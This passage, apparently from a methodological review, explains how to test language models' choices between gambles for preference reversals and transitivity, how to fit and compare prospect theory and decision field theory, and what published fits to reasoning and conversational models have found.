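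This calculation treats choices and prices as independent, so random variation in either one raises the rate. The smallest rate that the same proportions allow is

|c − v|

or 0.45 in the example. However the researcher matches individual choices with individual prices, at least 45% of the matches must disagree.

These are the averages over the four models in the main prompt format, which gave probabilities as decimals:

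| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose P, priced D higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose D, priced P higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Forced minimum | 34.2% | 27.1% |

A model that chose and priced at random would have an inconsistency rate of about 50%, so the observed 48.4% is weak evidence of a real reversal by itself. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence, because random answers would produce both kinds equally often, but the classic kind was four to five times as common as the other. More reasoning reduced the inconsistency rate by 17.7 percentage points. A lower forced minimum accounted for 7.1 of those points, and the other 10.6 came from the part that random variation could explain.

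All four models became more consistent at their highest reasoning setting, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a similar finding by Tak and colleagues, who tested whether models follow the rules behind expected utility theory. Violations were widespread, but models that used more reasoning tokens followed the rules substantially better.

The forum post acknowledges the experiment's limits. Providers' reasoning settings may change several things at once, so the result can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Visible answers were also about ten times as long at the highest settings, except Gemini's. The classic human studies found reversals within the same person, whereas here every choice and price came from a separate conversation. The reversals might occur because a model switches between several coherent ways of answering, or because it learned the pattern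 from published examples, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The post proposes one follow-up that would ask for choices and prices in the same session and another that would use less familiar gambles.

Some problems are less likely because the experiment's plan was fixed in advance (preregistered), the order of the gambles was balanced, no model refused outright, and only nine replies were unreadable. Inconsistency was also low in pairs with a dominated gamble, so a general inability to compare gambles probably doesn't explain the inconsistency in other pairs.

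A large forced minimum does not always indicate a preference reversal. A model that chooses P 95% of the time but prices it higher only 60% of the time has a minimum of 0.35, even though it favours P in both tasks. Noisier prices could explain the gap. Ties can also raise the minimum. If a model prices both gambles at $8 and always chooses the safer one, c is 1 and v is 0.5, so both the inconsistency rate and the minimum are 0.5, although someone who values two gambles equally can choose either without contradiction. The evidence for a reversal is clearer when c and v fall on opposite sides of 50%, as in the worked example. Researchers should report the share of such pairs and count ties separately.

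### One ranking or a mixture of rankings

Choices among three or more gambles can reveal inconsistency without any prices. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who chooses variably will sometimes break this rule by accident, so researchers instead test whether the choice proportions meet certain conditions.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) sets out three such conditions. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half of the time, A also beats C at least half of the time. The strong version is the requirement that decision field theory can break, and the moderate version falls in between. CPT with the logistic rule implies even more than the strong version, because the difference in value between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. If A beats B and B beats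 C 90% of the time each, the two odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 81 to 1, so A should beat C about 99% of the time.

Choices that come from one fixed ranking plus error must at least satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. This condition allows any amount of error as long as the higher-ranked option in each pair is chosen at least half of the time. In a mixture of rankings, the chooser instead draws a complete ranking for each answer, as in the random-preference models described earlier. A mixture can produce a majority cycle. If a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

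But a mixture cannot produce every pattern. Its choice proportions must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for the three options in every order. The reason is that any single ranking that places A above B and B above C must also place A above C. The expression is therefore at most 1 for each ranking, and averaging cannot raise it above 1. With up to five options, passing this test for every set of three is enough to show that some mixture fits. These four examples show how the two tests can differ:

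| A over B | B over C | A over C | One ranking plus error | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | Possible | Possible |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Possible | Impossible |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Impossible | Possible |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | Impossible | Impossible |

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied both tests to moral judgments. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, for example cheating strangers at cards or swerving to run over a squirrel. Each set contained seven acts, one for each moral principle, which made 21 pairs. With six sets, two orders of presentation and five models, they had 60 groups of choice probabilities to test. They turned reasoning off and read the probabilities from the first token.

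To test for one ranking plus error, they checked every set of three acts for a majority cycle. A stricter test required the higher-ranked act to win at least 90% of the time in every pair. With seven acts, the inequality above can't settle whether a mixture fits, so they listed all 5,040 possible rankings and searched by computer for weights that would reproduce the 21 pairwise probabilities. Of the 60 groups, 36 were compatible with one ranking plus error, 8 passed the 90% test, and 13 were compatible with a mixture.

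Order again made a large difference: when Wasson and colleagues swapped the first and second act in every pair, the ranking or the violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. When they averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six sets, however, four of the five models passed both tests. For three of those four, the ranking in the averaged data didn't match the ranking from any single set. An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging can hide a failure on the mixture test but can't cause one. Averaging can either create or destroy the pattern expected from one ranking plus error.

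For models that answer directly, the result of the mixture test also depends on temperature. In the third row of the table, the expression equals 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, so a mixture is possible. At a temperature of 0.5, the three proportions become 69%, 69% and 31%, the expression rises to 1.08 and no mixture fits. The majority cycle is present at both temperatures, because dividing the log-odds by the temperature never moves a proportion across 50%. A researcher can therefore test one-word answers for cycles at any temperature above zero, but should report the temperature with any result about mixtures.

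Most studies have only sampled answers, so they need a statistical test. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that calling a person's preferences intransitive requires evidence beyond reasonable doubt, and that unambiguous evidence has been lacking. A few surprising answers, or a proportion of 48% where the rule requires at least 50%, would not meet that standard.

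Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested gambles in this way in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. One of their five sets of gambles comes from a 1969 experiment by Tversky and runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 through an 8/24 chance of $4.75 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A chooser who ignores small differences in probability takes the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, but may switch to the likelier prize when comparing the first gamble with the last. That switch makes the preferences cyclic.

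Song and colleagues collected 60,000 answers from ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, using six ways of writing the probabilities and prizes. For each set of gambles, format and language model, they compared how well the data fitted each kind of transitivity with how well they fitted a statistical model without that restriction. Of the 600 comparisons, 11 showed substantial evidence of a violation, all in models trained for conversation. But the researchers pooled the two orders in which each pair of gambles was presented before testing. A language model that always took the first gamble would therefore have appeared to choose each gamble in a pair 50% of the time, which is compatible with both kinds of transitivity. The small number of violations therefore doesn't show that these models had stable preferences between the gambles.

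Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found far more inconsistency, although not with gambles. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than one ranking with independent noise could explain. Significant violations remained even when the wording and order stayed the same. Assuming several rankings often predicted new answers better than assuming one. For Gemma 4 31B, however, one ranking was enough in three of the four tasks, and only the jokes task required more, at about three rankings.

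Chawla and colleagues see this as evidence that models contain several coherent sets of preferences. The low pass rate for mixtures in Wasson's study doesn't directly contradict them, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without reproducing every proportion. The earlier example from decision field theory also showed that a violation of strong transitivity doesn't rule out fixed values. A majority cycle is stronger evidence against fixed values, and Chawla and colleagues report some.

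### What a noise term can absorb

Sensitivity alone cannot describe a model that occasionally answers at random however obvious the choice is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* therefore adds a lapse probability, ε. With two options, the rule becomes

P(gamble) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) × L

where L is the probability from the logistic rule.

The share of answers that pick a dominated option can separate the two kinds of noise. If a model takes $8 over $20 in 3% of answers, sensitivity can hardly be the cause, and ε is about 6%. Pairs of similar amounts test the logistic rule itself. With a β of 0.5, the rule predicted that a model would choose $30 over $31 in 43% of answers, so a model that never makes this mistake has a different kind of noise. The design above collects 200 answers to questions with a dominated option. If none of them picks that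 option, the average rate for such questions is probably below 1.5%.

A noise term can only excuse answers that vary around a preference. It cannot explain why the preferred option changes when the gambles stay the same. The table below assumes that each result is too large for sampling error and that noise lets the option with the higher value win at least half of the time:

| Result | Can noise explain it? | Does it count against a single value function? |
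|---|---|---|
| Different answers to an identical prompt | Yes, through β | No |
| Dominated option chosen occasionally | Yes, through β or ε | No |
| Dominated option chosen more than half of the time | No | Yes, if more money is always better |
| Shift with order or label | No, but a separate term for position or label may | Only if that term cannot account for it |
| Shift between neutral paraphrases | Only if the wording changes β or ε | Yes, if the majority choice changes |
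| Shift between gain and loss frames | Only if the frame changes β or ε | Yes, if the majority choice changes and there is no separate evidence that the reference point moved |
| Strong transitivity fails but weak transitivity holds | Not logistic noise, but noise that depends on the pair can | No |
| Majority cycle within one version of the prompt | No | Yes, though a mixture of rankings may fit |
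| Mixture inequality fails but weak transitivity holds | Yes, if noise differs between pairs | No, but it rules out a mixture |
| Majority chooses P but prices D higher | Only if noise pushes prices in one direction | Yes, if the same values must explain both choices and prices |

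## Fitting the models and judging the fit

To fit a model of risky choice, the researcher first counts the safe and risky choices for each question and each order of the options. The researcher then searches for the parameter values that make these counts most probable.

### The likelihood of the answers

Suppose a theory predicts that a model will take the safe option with probability p, and the model does so in k of n independent answers. The log-likelihood of those answers is

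k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)

The full binomial formula has one more term, which doesn't depend on p and so doesn't affect which parameters fit best. Log-likelihoods are zero or negative, and values closer to zero indicate a better fit. The fit maximises their sum over all questions.

For example, suppose 8 of 10 answers to a question are safe and the theory predicts 0.90:

| | Predicted probability | Log-likelihood |
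|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipping | 0.50 | 10 × ln(0.5) = −6.93 |
| Theory | 0.90 | 8 × ln(0.9) + 2 × ln(0.1) = −5.45 |
| Saturated model | 0.80 | 8 × ln(0.8) + 2 × ln(0.2) = −5.00 |

The saturated model has a separate parameter for every question, set to the observed proportion. It explains nothing, but no theory can have a higher likelihood. A common measure of fit, McFadden's R², compares the theory with coin-flipping:

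R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the theory) / (log-likelihood of coin-flipping)

The pseudo-R² here is 1 − 5.45/6.93 = 0.21. Even the saturated model reaches only 0.28, so 0.21 is a better fit than it would be on a scale where models could reach 1.

This ceiling depends on how variable the answers are. If a model takes the safe option 60% of the time on every question, a theory that predicts exactly 60% has an R² of 0.03. A low R² can therefore come from noisy answers rather than a wrong theory. Wang and colleagues treat an R² below 0.10 as a sign that prospect theory has no explanatory power, but no theory can reach 0.10 if the model takes the safe option between 32% and 68% of the time on every question. In one of their conditions, which described the riskier option's chances in words, the fit to the small model Mistral-7B had an R² of only 0.056, but the fitted predictions were off by just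 7 percentage points on average.

R² also doesn't show whether chance could explain the gap between the theory and the saturated model. A better measure for this is the deviance, which is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the theory is right, the deviance for one question averages about 1 and exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. In the example it is 0.89, so the ten answers give no reason to doubt the prediction of 0.90. With 80 safe answers out of 100, R² and its ceiling would stay the same, but the deviance would be 8.9, which is strong evidence against the prediction. Over a whole set of questions, a correct theory should have a deviance of roughly the number of questions minus the number of fitted parameters. (This rule is unreliable when many proportions are close to 0% or 100%.)

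Ge and colleagues minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed proportions instead of maximising the likelihood. Squared error penalises overconfident predictions less heavily. If the theory had predicted 0.99 in the example, its squared error would still be smaller than that of coin-flipping (0.04 against 0.09), but its log-likelihood would be lower (−9.29 against −6.93). When a model is fitted by maximum likelihood, a few random answers to easy questions can therefore distort the whole fit. Adding the lapse probability ε prevents this.

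### Searching for the best parameters

The search needs limits because the best-fitting value of a parameter can be infinite. Ge and colleagues kept every parameter between 0.01 and 1,000. They also divided all payoffs by the largest in the batch, so their sensitivities can't be compared with sensitivities per dollar. A paper should state its bounds and units, since an estimate that sits at a bound mostly reflects the researcher's choice of bound.

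The search also needs several starting points. It usually changes the parameters in small steps that improve the fit and stops when no small step helps, even if a better solution lies further away. Suppose a language model takes the gamble in pair 1 (an 80% chance of $40 against a sure $30) 42% of the time. With γ and β both fixed at 1, α = 0.65 and α = 0.24 both predict 42%. As α falls from 1, the gamble at first becomes less attractive, but below about 0.5 the values of all amounts move so close together that the predicted proportion rises back towards 50%. A search that starts at α = 1 will therefore find 0.65, and one that starts at α = 0.1 will find 0.24.

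More questions usually make one solution fit better than the other, but a search can still stop at the worse one. Ge and colleagues ran every fit from 20 starting points and kept the best result. Some starting points were fixed, such as risk neutrality with very high sensitivity, and others were random. For their full version of prospect theory, they also started from the best-fitting values from two simpler versions.

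*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) avoids the problem by using a different value function. The language models in the study chose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The value of a portfolio is linear in the risk-aversion parameter, so the parameter equals how strongly choices respond to risk divided by how strongly they respond to return. For one-word answers, changing the temperature multiplies both responses by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

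Wang and Ge both used a parametric bootstrap to measure the precision of their estimates. They simulated new answers from the fitted model, refitted the parameters to those answers, and repeated this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the new estimates. Each refit, too, needs several starting points. Some of the intervals that Ge and colleagues report for β have no width, such as 832 to 832, probably because the search never moved β from its starting value.

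A parametric bootstrap assumes that the theory is right and measures only sampling error. Wang and colleagues' interval for the curvature of Llama-3.1-8B runs from 0.578 to 0.592, although the fitted model's predictions were off by 33 percentage points on average. The interval is narrow because they collected so many answers. Resampling whole questions from the real data gives a more useful interval, because it shows how much the estimate depends on a few gambles.

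### When different parameters predict the same choices

Some parameters can't be estimated separately, however many answers a researcher collects. The simplest case is the one mentioned earlier, where λ and β appear only as a product in choices between losses. If a model must choose between losing s for sure and a gamble that loses x with probability p, CPT with the logistic rule gives these log-odds of taking the gamble:

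β × λ × (s^α − w(p) × x^α)

If β × λ is 1 and questions about gains give a β of 0.5, then either λ is 2 or the model responds twice as sharply to differences between losses as to differences between gains.

A mixed gamble can settle this. Suppose a language model can accept or decline an even chance of winning $130 or losing $100. With α and γ at 1, a language model with λ = 2 values the gamble at 65 − 100 = −35 and will usually decline it, while one with λ = 1 values it at 65 − 50 = 15 and will usually accept it, however sharply it responds to losses. *Theory as data compression* (2026), which studies how many patterns of choice different models of risky choice allow, leaves λ out of its version of CPT because its data include no mixed gambles.

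Mixed gambles can still give a misleading estimate of λ if the model is generally reluctant to accept gambles. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, which concerns human choices, reports that estimates of λ and of this reluctance are highly correlated and that neither is reliable. With a single prize, the two can be impossible to separate. A model with λ = 2 is indifferent between accepting and declining an even chance of winning $130 or losing $65. A model with λ = 1 and the right amount of general reluctance is also indifferent at $65, and if its sensitivity is twice as high, its predicted acceptance rate matches the first model's at every other loss too. The specification above therefore includes a second prize of $47. With that prize, the loss-averse model would usually accept gambles with losses of up to about $23, while the reluctant one would usually decline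 even a loss of $7.

Fixing β at 1 causes a different problem, because a low α may then partly reflect noise, as with Wang and colleagues' formula. Suppose a language model values every dollar equally but responds weakly to differences, with a β of 0.1. The gambles in pairs 1 and 2 are each worth $2 more than the sure $30, so the model takes each of them 55% of the time. If a researcher fixes β and γ at 1, only a lower α can match this rate. Pair 1 alone gives an α of 0.82 and pair 2 alone gives 0.53, and both look like risk aversion. If the model gives one-word answers, halving the temperature would raise pair 2's estimate to 0.66.

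If the model always took both gambles, the estimate would move in the opposite direction. At β = 1 and α = 1, the theory predicts that the model would take each gamble only 88% of the time. A larger α brings the prediction closer to 100%, so the model would look risk-seeking. When Ge and colleagues fixed β at 1 as a check, one fitted exponent reached 391.

Leaving β free doesn't help if a model answers each question the same way every time. Suppose it always chooses an even chance of $130 over a sure $60, but always chooses a sure $70 over that gamble. A higher β always improves the fit, so the fitted β ends up at its upper bound. With γ at 1, almost any α between 0.90 and 1.12 then fits about equally well, and the software returns whichever value its search stopped at. This may be why Ge and colleagues' two versions of prospect theory gave GPT-5.1 exponents of 0.87 and 1.33 with almost the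 same error.

More answers to the same two questions would not narrow the range, but new sure amounts would. If the model switches between $64 and $66, α must lie between 0.98 and 1.02. Researchers can find such ranges by fixing α at a series of values and refitting the other parameters at each one. Every α whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best belongs in the 95% interval. This is called a profile likelihood. (The cut-off is approximate when another parameter is at a bound, as β is here.)

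### Recovering known parameters

The planned number of answers may be too small to separate the parameters, even when algebra shows that they can be separated in principle. Researchers can check for this with a parameter recovery study before they question any language model. They pick parameter values, simulate answers to the planned questions, fit the theory to those answers and compare the estimates with the true values. The simulations should cover the whole range of parameter values that a real language model might plausibly have.

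Such studies have repeatedly found problems with CPT. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* summarises one by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, who found the loss-aversion parameter, λ, hard to recover. Their version of the theory had separate curvatures for gains and losses, and estimates of the loss curvature were correlated with estimates of λ because both parameters determine how much a loss counts. Using one curvature for both gains and losses removes this correlation, but only by assuming that the two curvatures are equal.

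In Helzner's simulations of choices with unknown odds, his model recovered sensitivity well, but the answers gave little information about beliefs and utilities because different combinations of the two fitted almost equally well. Adding choices with known odds makes the utilities identifiable in principle, since beliefs do not affect those choices. But when Helzner compared designs with the same total number of choices, including known odds narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%.

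His software also passed a calibration test, which checks whether intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Very wide intervals can pass this test, so a researcher still needs to check that the intervals are narrow enough to be useful.

Researchers often summarize recovery with the correlation between true and estimated values. *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, a study of how people gamble when others are watching, used this measure. The average error also matters for reporting a model's risk attitude. If every estimate of α were 0.2 too low, the correlation would still be perfect, but a risk-neutral model would appear risk-averse.

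Researchers should also fit the model to answers from simulated choosers that violate the theory, such as a coin-flipper, a program that always takes the first option, and a chooser whose curvature varies from one answer to the next. If any of these produces human-like parameters, the same parameters from a language model would be weak evidence of a risk attitude.

Kovalenko and colleagues note that when data are sparse, changing one answer sometimes greatly alters the estimates for an individual. They had only 91 questions per person, so they used a hierarchical fit, which pulls each person's estimates towards the values common in the group. With language models, asking more questions is usually better, because a hierarchical fit across models would pull the estimates for unusual models towards the average and make the differences between models look smaller.

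### Predicting held-out gambles

A fitted theory should predict answers to gambles that the researcher left out of the fit. Leaving out some answers to each question is not enough. Kovalenko and colleagues fitted their models to the first session and used them to predict the second, which repeated the same questions. With people, this tests whether preferences are stable. A language model's second batch of answers to the same prompt differs from the first only by chance, so even the saturated model would predict it well.

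The theory should also be compared with simple models. In the table below, the fixed-rate model predicts the same rate of gambling whatever the payoffs. Expected value with noise is CPT with α, γ and λ all set to 1, which leaves only β to fit. The rule "take the likelier win" predicts that the language model chooses the option with the higher chance of winning, except for errors at a constant rate.

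The table uses invented data with 52 answers per question. In the two questions used for fitting, the sure option is $30, and the model takes the wide gamble (an 80% chance of $40) 32 times and the narrow gamble ($36 or $28 with equal chances) 46 times. In the two held-out questions, the sure option is $34, and the model takes the wide gamble 20 times and the narrow one 6 times. All the counts are as close as possible to what simple DFT predicts, so simple DFT's success here is not evidence for it.

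| | Fitted parameters | R² on fitted questions | R² on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed rate | 1 | 0.19 | −0.60 |
| Take the likelier win | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value with noise | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| CPT with γ = 1 | 2 | 0.26 | −0.27 |
| Simple DFT | 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Saturated model, fitted to each set separately | 2 per set | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Cumulative prospect theory fits the first two questions as well as any theory could, because it has two parameters and two proportions to match. On the held-out questions it does worse than coin-flipping. For example, it predicts that the language model will take the wide gamble over $34 only 3% of the time, but the language model does so in 20 of 52 answers (38%). Expected value with noise fits the first two questions less closely but predicts the held-out answers far better.

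A standard significance test on the fitted questions would have been misleading. Expected value with noise is a special case of CPT, so a likelihood-ratio test can compare them. Twice the difference between their log-likelihoods is 10.5, well above the 3.84 needed to justify one extra parameter. This correctly shows that expected value with noise is incomplete, but it doesn't show that curvature is the right addition.

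Some studies count how many individual choices a theory predicts correctly. Kovalenko and colleagues point out that variation in a language model's choices limits this score. If the language model takes the safe option 80% of the time on every question, even a perfect theory can predict only about 80% of its individual choices. Log-likelihood and the error in predicted proportions are better measures.

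### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| β at its upper bound | Unanimous answers | Add questions near the switching point and report a range for α |
| α, γ or λ at a bound | The questions contain too little information about the parameter, or the theory is wrong | Check recovery, add suitable gambles and don't interpret the value |
| α or λ moves from one side of 1 to the other between starting points or bootstrap samples | Several solutions fit about equally well | Plot the profile likelihood and don't report a direction |
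| An interval has no width or excludes its own estimate | The search got stuck | Use several starting points for every bootstrap refit |
| Narrow intervals but large prediction errors | Many answers, wrong theory | Report the errors first and treat the parameters as unreliable |
| Good fit but poor prediction of held-out gambles | Too many parameters, or a wrong theory that fits a narrow set of gambles | Use a simpler model or a wider set of gambles |
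| Parameters change with the order of the options | A habit of picking one position | Fit each order separately, then add a term for position |

The position term adds a constant b to the log-odds of choosing the gamble when the gamble comes first and subtracts b when it comes second. If α still differs between the orders after this correction, no single α describes the model. This is a real concern because Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option could change the value a model assigned to it.

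### Comparing CPT with DFT

A comparison of DFT and CPT is fair only if both models have the same options for curved values, probability weighting, lapses and the position term. If only DFT allowed curved values, for example, a better fit for DFT might show only that the values are curved.

For a gamble that pays x or y, with x larger, against a sure amount, the two theories can share everything except the last step. Let w be the weight of the larger payoff. The difference in value and its spread are

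d = w × v(x) + (1 − w) × v(y) − v(sure)

s = √(w × (1 − w)) × (v(x) − v(y))

The log-odds of taking the gamble are then

CPT: β × d

DFT: 2 × k × d/s

Both theories now have a curvature parameter, a weighting parameter and a sensitivity parameter. They differ only in whether spread makes the choice harder. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) uses a more general form of this idea, in which the choice depends on the options' difference in value divided by a measure of their dissimilarity. That model would be a useful third one to compare.

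*Theory as data compression* stresses that models with the same number of parameters can allow very different ranges of choices, and that the gambles in an experiment can favour one model over another. A model recovery study can reveal these problems. *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* simulated choices from each of its candidate models, fitted all the models to each simulated data set and counted how often each one won. If CPT won 40% of the time on answers simulated from DFT, a win for CPT on real answers would be weak evidence for CPT over DFT.

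The likelihood-ratio test doesn't apply here because neither theory is a special case of the other. The usual alternatives, AIC and BIC, penalise each parameter, so if the theories have the same number of parameters, both criteria rank the one with the higher likelihood first. Log-likelihood on held-out pairs is a more direct test and also penalises flexibility that doesn't improve prediction.

The held-out pairs should include some for which the theories make clearly different predictions. In the example above, DFT predicts a 38% chance of choosing the wide gamble over $34, and CPT predicts 3%. If DFT is right, its log-likelihood for ten answers to this question will be about 7 units higher than CPT's on average, which is strong evidence. If the predictions were 60% and 55%, it would take about 1,400 answers to get the same amount of evidence.

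The researcher can use the fitted parameters to construct such pairs, as Scheibehenne and colleagues did with people. The researcher must choose the pairs before collecting any answers, and should test the predictions of the other competing models on them too. If expected value with noise predicts the answers as well as CPT and DFT do, the simplest conclusion is that the language model tends to choose the option with the higher expected value and sometimes errs, and that the fitted curvature adds nothing.

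## What fits to language models have found

Studies that fit prospect theory to language models have reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. Ge and colleagues obtained almost perfect fits for reasoning models, but Wang and colleagues concluded that the theory does not reliably describe language models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, prospect theory fit eight of nine models better than simpler theories did, but the models showed little loss aversion, the theory's best-known feature.

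Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) fits a language model that distorts amounts and probabilities as people do. It also fits any language model that calculates expected values and picks the larger one, because CPT reduces to expected value when its parameters for curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting all equal 1. Most of the good fits published so far seem to come from models that calculate expected values.

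### Reasoning models choose by expected value

Ge and colleagues, who presented their study at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. Six of the 20 were intermediate training stages of one open family, Olmo 3. All of them chose within the same three pairs of gambles. The last column below applies typical human parameters (α = 0.88, γ = 0.61):

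| | Option A | Option B | Higher expected value | Human-like CPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A | A |
| Pair 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for sure | A | B |
| Pair 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B | A |

When the amounts become losses, every preference in the last two columns reverses. Pairs 2 and 3 can therefore distinguish a chooser who follows expected value from one with human-like distortions, but pair 1 can't.

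Each model saw the pairs as described gambles and as outcome histories, which were lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. With both orders of the options and three ways of asking for an explanation, this came to 324 questions per model, each asked ten times. Ge and colleagues then fitted a curvature, a probability weighting and separate sensitivities for gains and losses. The correlations below compare fitted with observed choice proportions:

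| | Described: α | γ | Correlation | Histories: α | γ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (conversational) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.57 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-Chat (conversational) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
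| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 0.79 | 2.17 | 0.55 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

A rule with no parameters to fit, always taking the higher expected value, described the three reasoning models' choices well. The correlations between their choices and the rule's were 0.86 to 1, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people. (Ge and colleagues suspect that people scored so low because the pairs resemble classic problems on which people depart from expected value.) None of the seven conversational models was close to people either. Their highest correlation with the human sample was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

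Ge and colleagues describe the fit correlations as results on held-out data. But there were only six distinct described questions, counting gains and losses separately, so the held-out answers can hardly have come from many new gambles. The near-perfect scores show that CPT can reproduce the reasoning models' choices on these pairs, but they are little evidence that it can do so on other gambles.

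Conversational models scored lower because their choices changed with the order of the options, the switch from gains to losses and the request for an explanation, while reasoning models hardly reacted to these changes. CPT predicts the same choice proportion for both orders, so a model that strongly favors one position can't score well, whatever its attitude to risk. Adding a term for position might have raised these correlations considerably.

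Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them back. The second result would be hard to understand if the mathematics had informed the choice, but as noted earlier, the models may have written the letter first. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it.

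### The same choices with different parameters

The curvature of 0.87 for GPT-5.1 suggests slight risk aversion. As mentioned earlier, the standard version of prospect theory fitted the same answers almost equally well with a curvature of 1.33, which suggests risk seeking. The two versions agree on the choices. This table shows how far the option with the higher expected value is ahead of the other one, in CPT value, under three sets of parameters:

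| | α = 1, γ = 1 | α = 0.87, γ = 0.81 | α = 1.33, γ = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Pair 2 | 14.3% | 0.5% | 32.5% |
| Pair 3 | 14.3% | 3.8% | 8.9% |

In each of the three pairs, the same option has the higher value whether the model is risk-neutral, mildly risk-averse or mildly risk-seeking. GPT-5.1's fitted sensitivity for gains was 1,000, the highest value the procedure allowed. At that sensitivity, a model almost always chooses the higher-valued option, even when the difference is small. Choices on these pairs therefore can't be used to distinguish between the three risk attitudes.

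The estimates for people changed much more. In the standard version, the human curvature for described gambles was 0.04 and the weighting was 0.13. With separate sensitivities for gains and losses, the curvature was 0.87 and the weighting was 0.79. The average squared error was 0.004 in both versions. Ge and colleagues attribute the change to λ and β being confounded in choices between losses, and prefer the version with separate sensitivities.

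Taken literally, the first set of values would make no sense as a description of people. At a curvature of 0.04, doubling a prize raises its value by less than 3%. At a weighting of 0.13, the formula gives a 10% chance more weight (0.011) than a 20% chance (0.010), so it no longer works as a weighting of probabilities.

The second set looks sensible, but choosers with nearly the same curvature and weighting can still choose quite differently. People's curvature of 0.87 and weighting of 0.79 are nearly identical to GPT-5.1's 0.87 and 0.81, which Ge and colleagues read as a sign of similar risk preferences. Under the human values, though, the two options in each pair are within 2% of each other, so the fit mainly describes people who were torn. In pair 2, the sure $3,500 is just ahead at a weighting of 0.79, and the gamble is just ahead at 0.81. GPT-5.1's very high sensitivity turns that tiny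 lead into a firm choice of the gamble.

### What outcome histories add

When gambles were presented as outcome histories, the reasoning models' estimates all fell between 0.98 and 1.01. These estimates are better evidence of risk neutrality than those from described gambles because they are based on many more distinct questions. Ge and colleagues drew eight histories for each pair, and chance made each history a slightly different gamble.

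(It probably used the frequencies in each history and not the underlying probabilities. In 20 draws from pair 1, the option with the lower expected value has the higher average almost half of the time. A model that averaged what it saw could then hardly match the underlying values with a correlation of 0.98.)

Most conversational models became much harder to fit when gambles were presented as histories of payoffs. Comparing values from a list of 100 payoffs first requires counting or adding, and a model that answers immediately has no intermediate steps in which to do this. This agrees with the letter-counting experiments of Xue and colleagues described earlier, in which direct answers were hardly better than uninformed guesses. Some small reasoning models also became harder to fit. The fit correlation of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained for mathematics, dropped from 1.00 for described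 gambles to 0.54 for histories.

Ge and colleagues also report that histories made the frontier models more similar to people. For reasoning models, this is partly because seeing histories moved people's choices towards expected value, which the models were already following.

### Mathematical training or reasoning before the answer

Ge and colleagues trace the difference between the two groups to training in mathematical reasoning. They compared closely related open models. On described gambles, the fit correlation was 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.00 for its mathematical counterpart, 0.57 and 0.99 for two versions of Qwen3-30B, and 0.73 and 1.00 for two versions of Olmo-3-7B. The reasoning versions also had much higher sensitivities.

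The developers of the Olmo family published models from several stages of training, so the stages can be compared. The reasoning version already had a correlation of 1.00 after the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and the correlation changed little in later stages.

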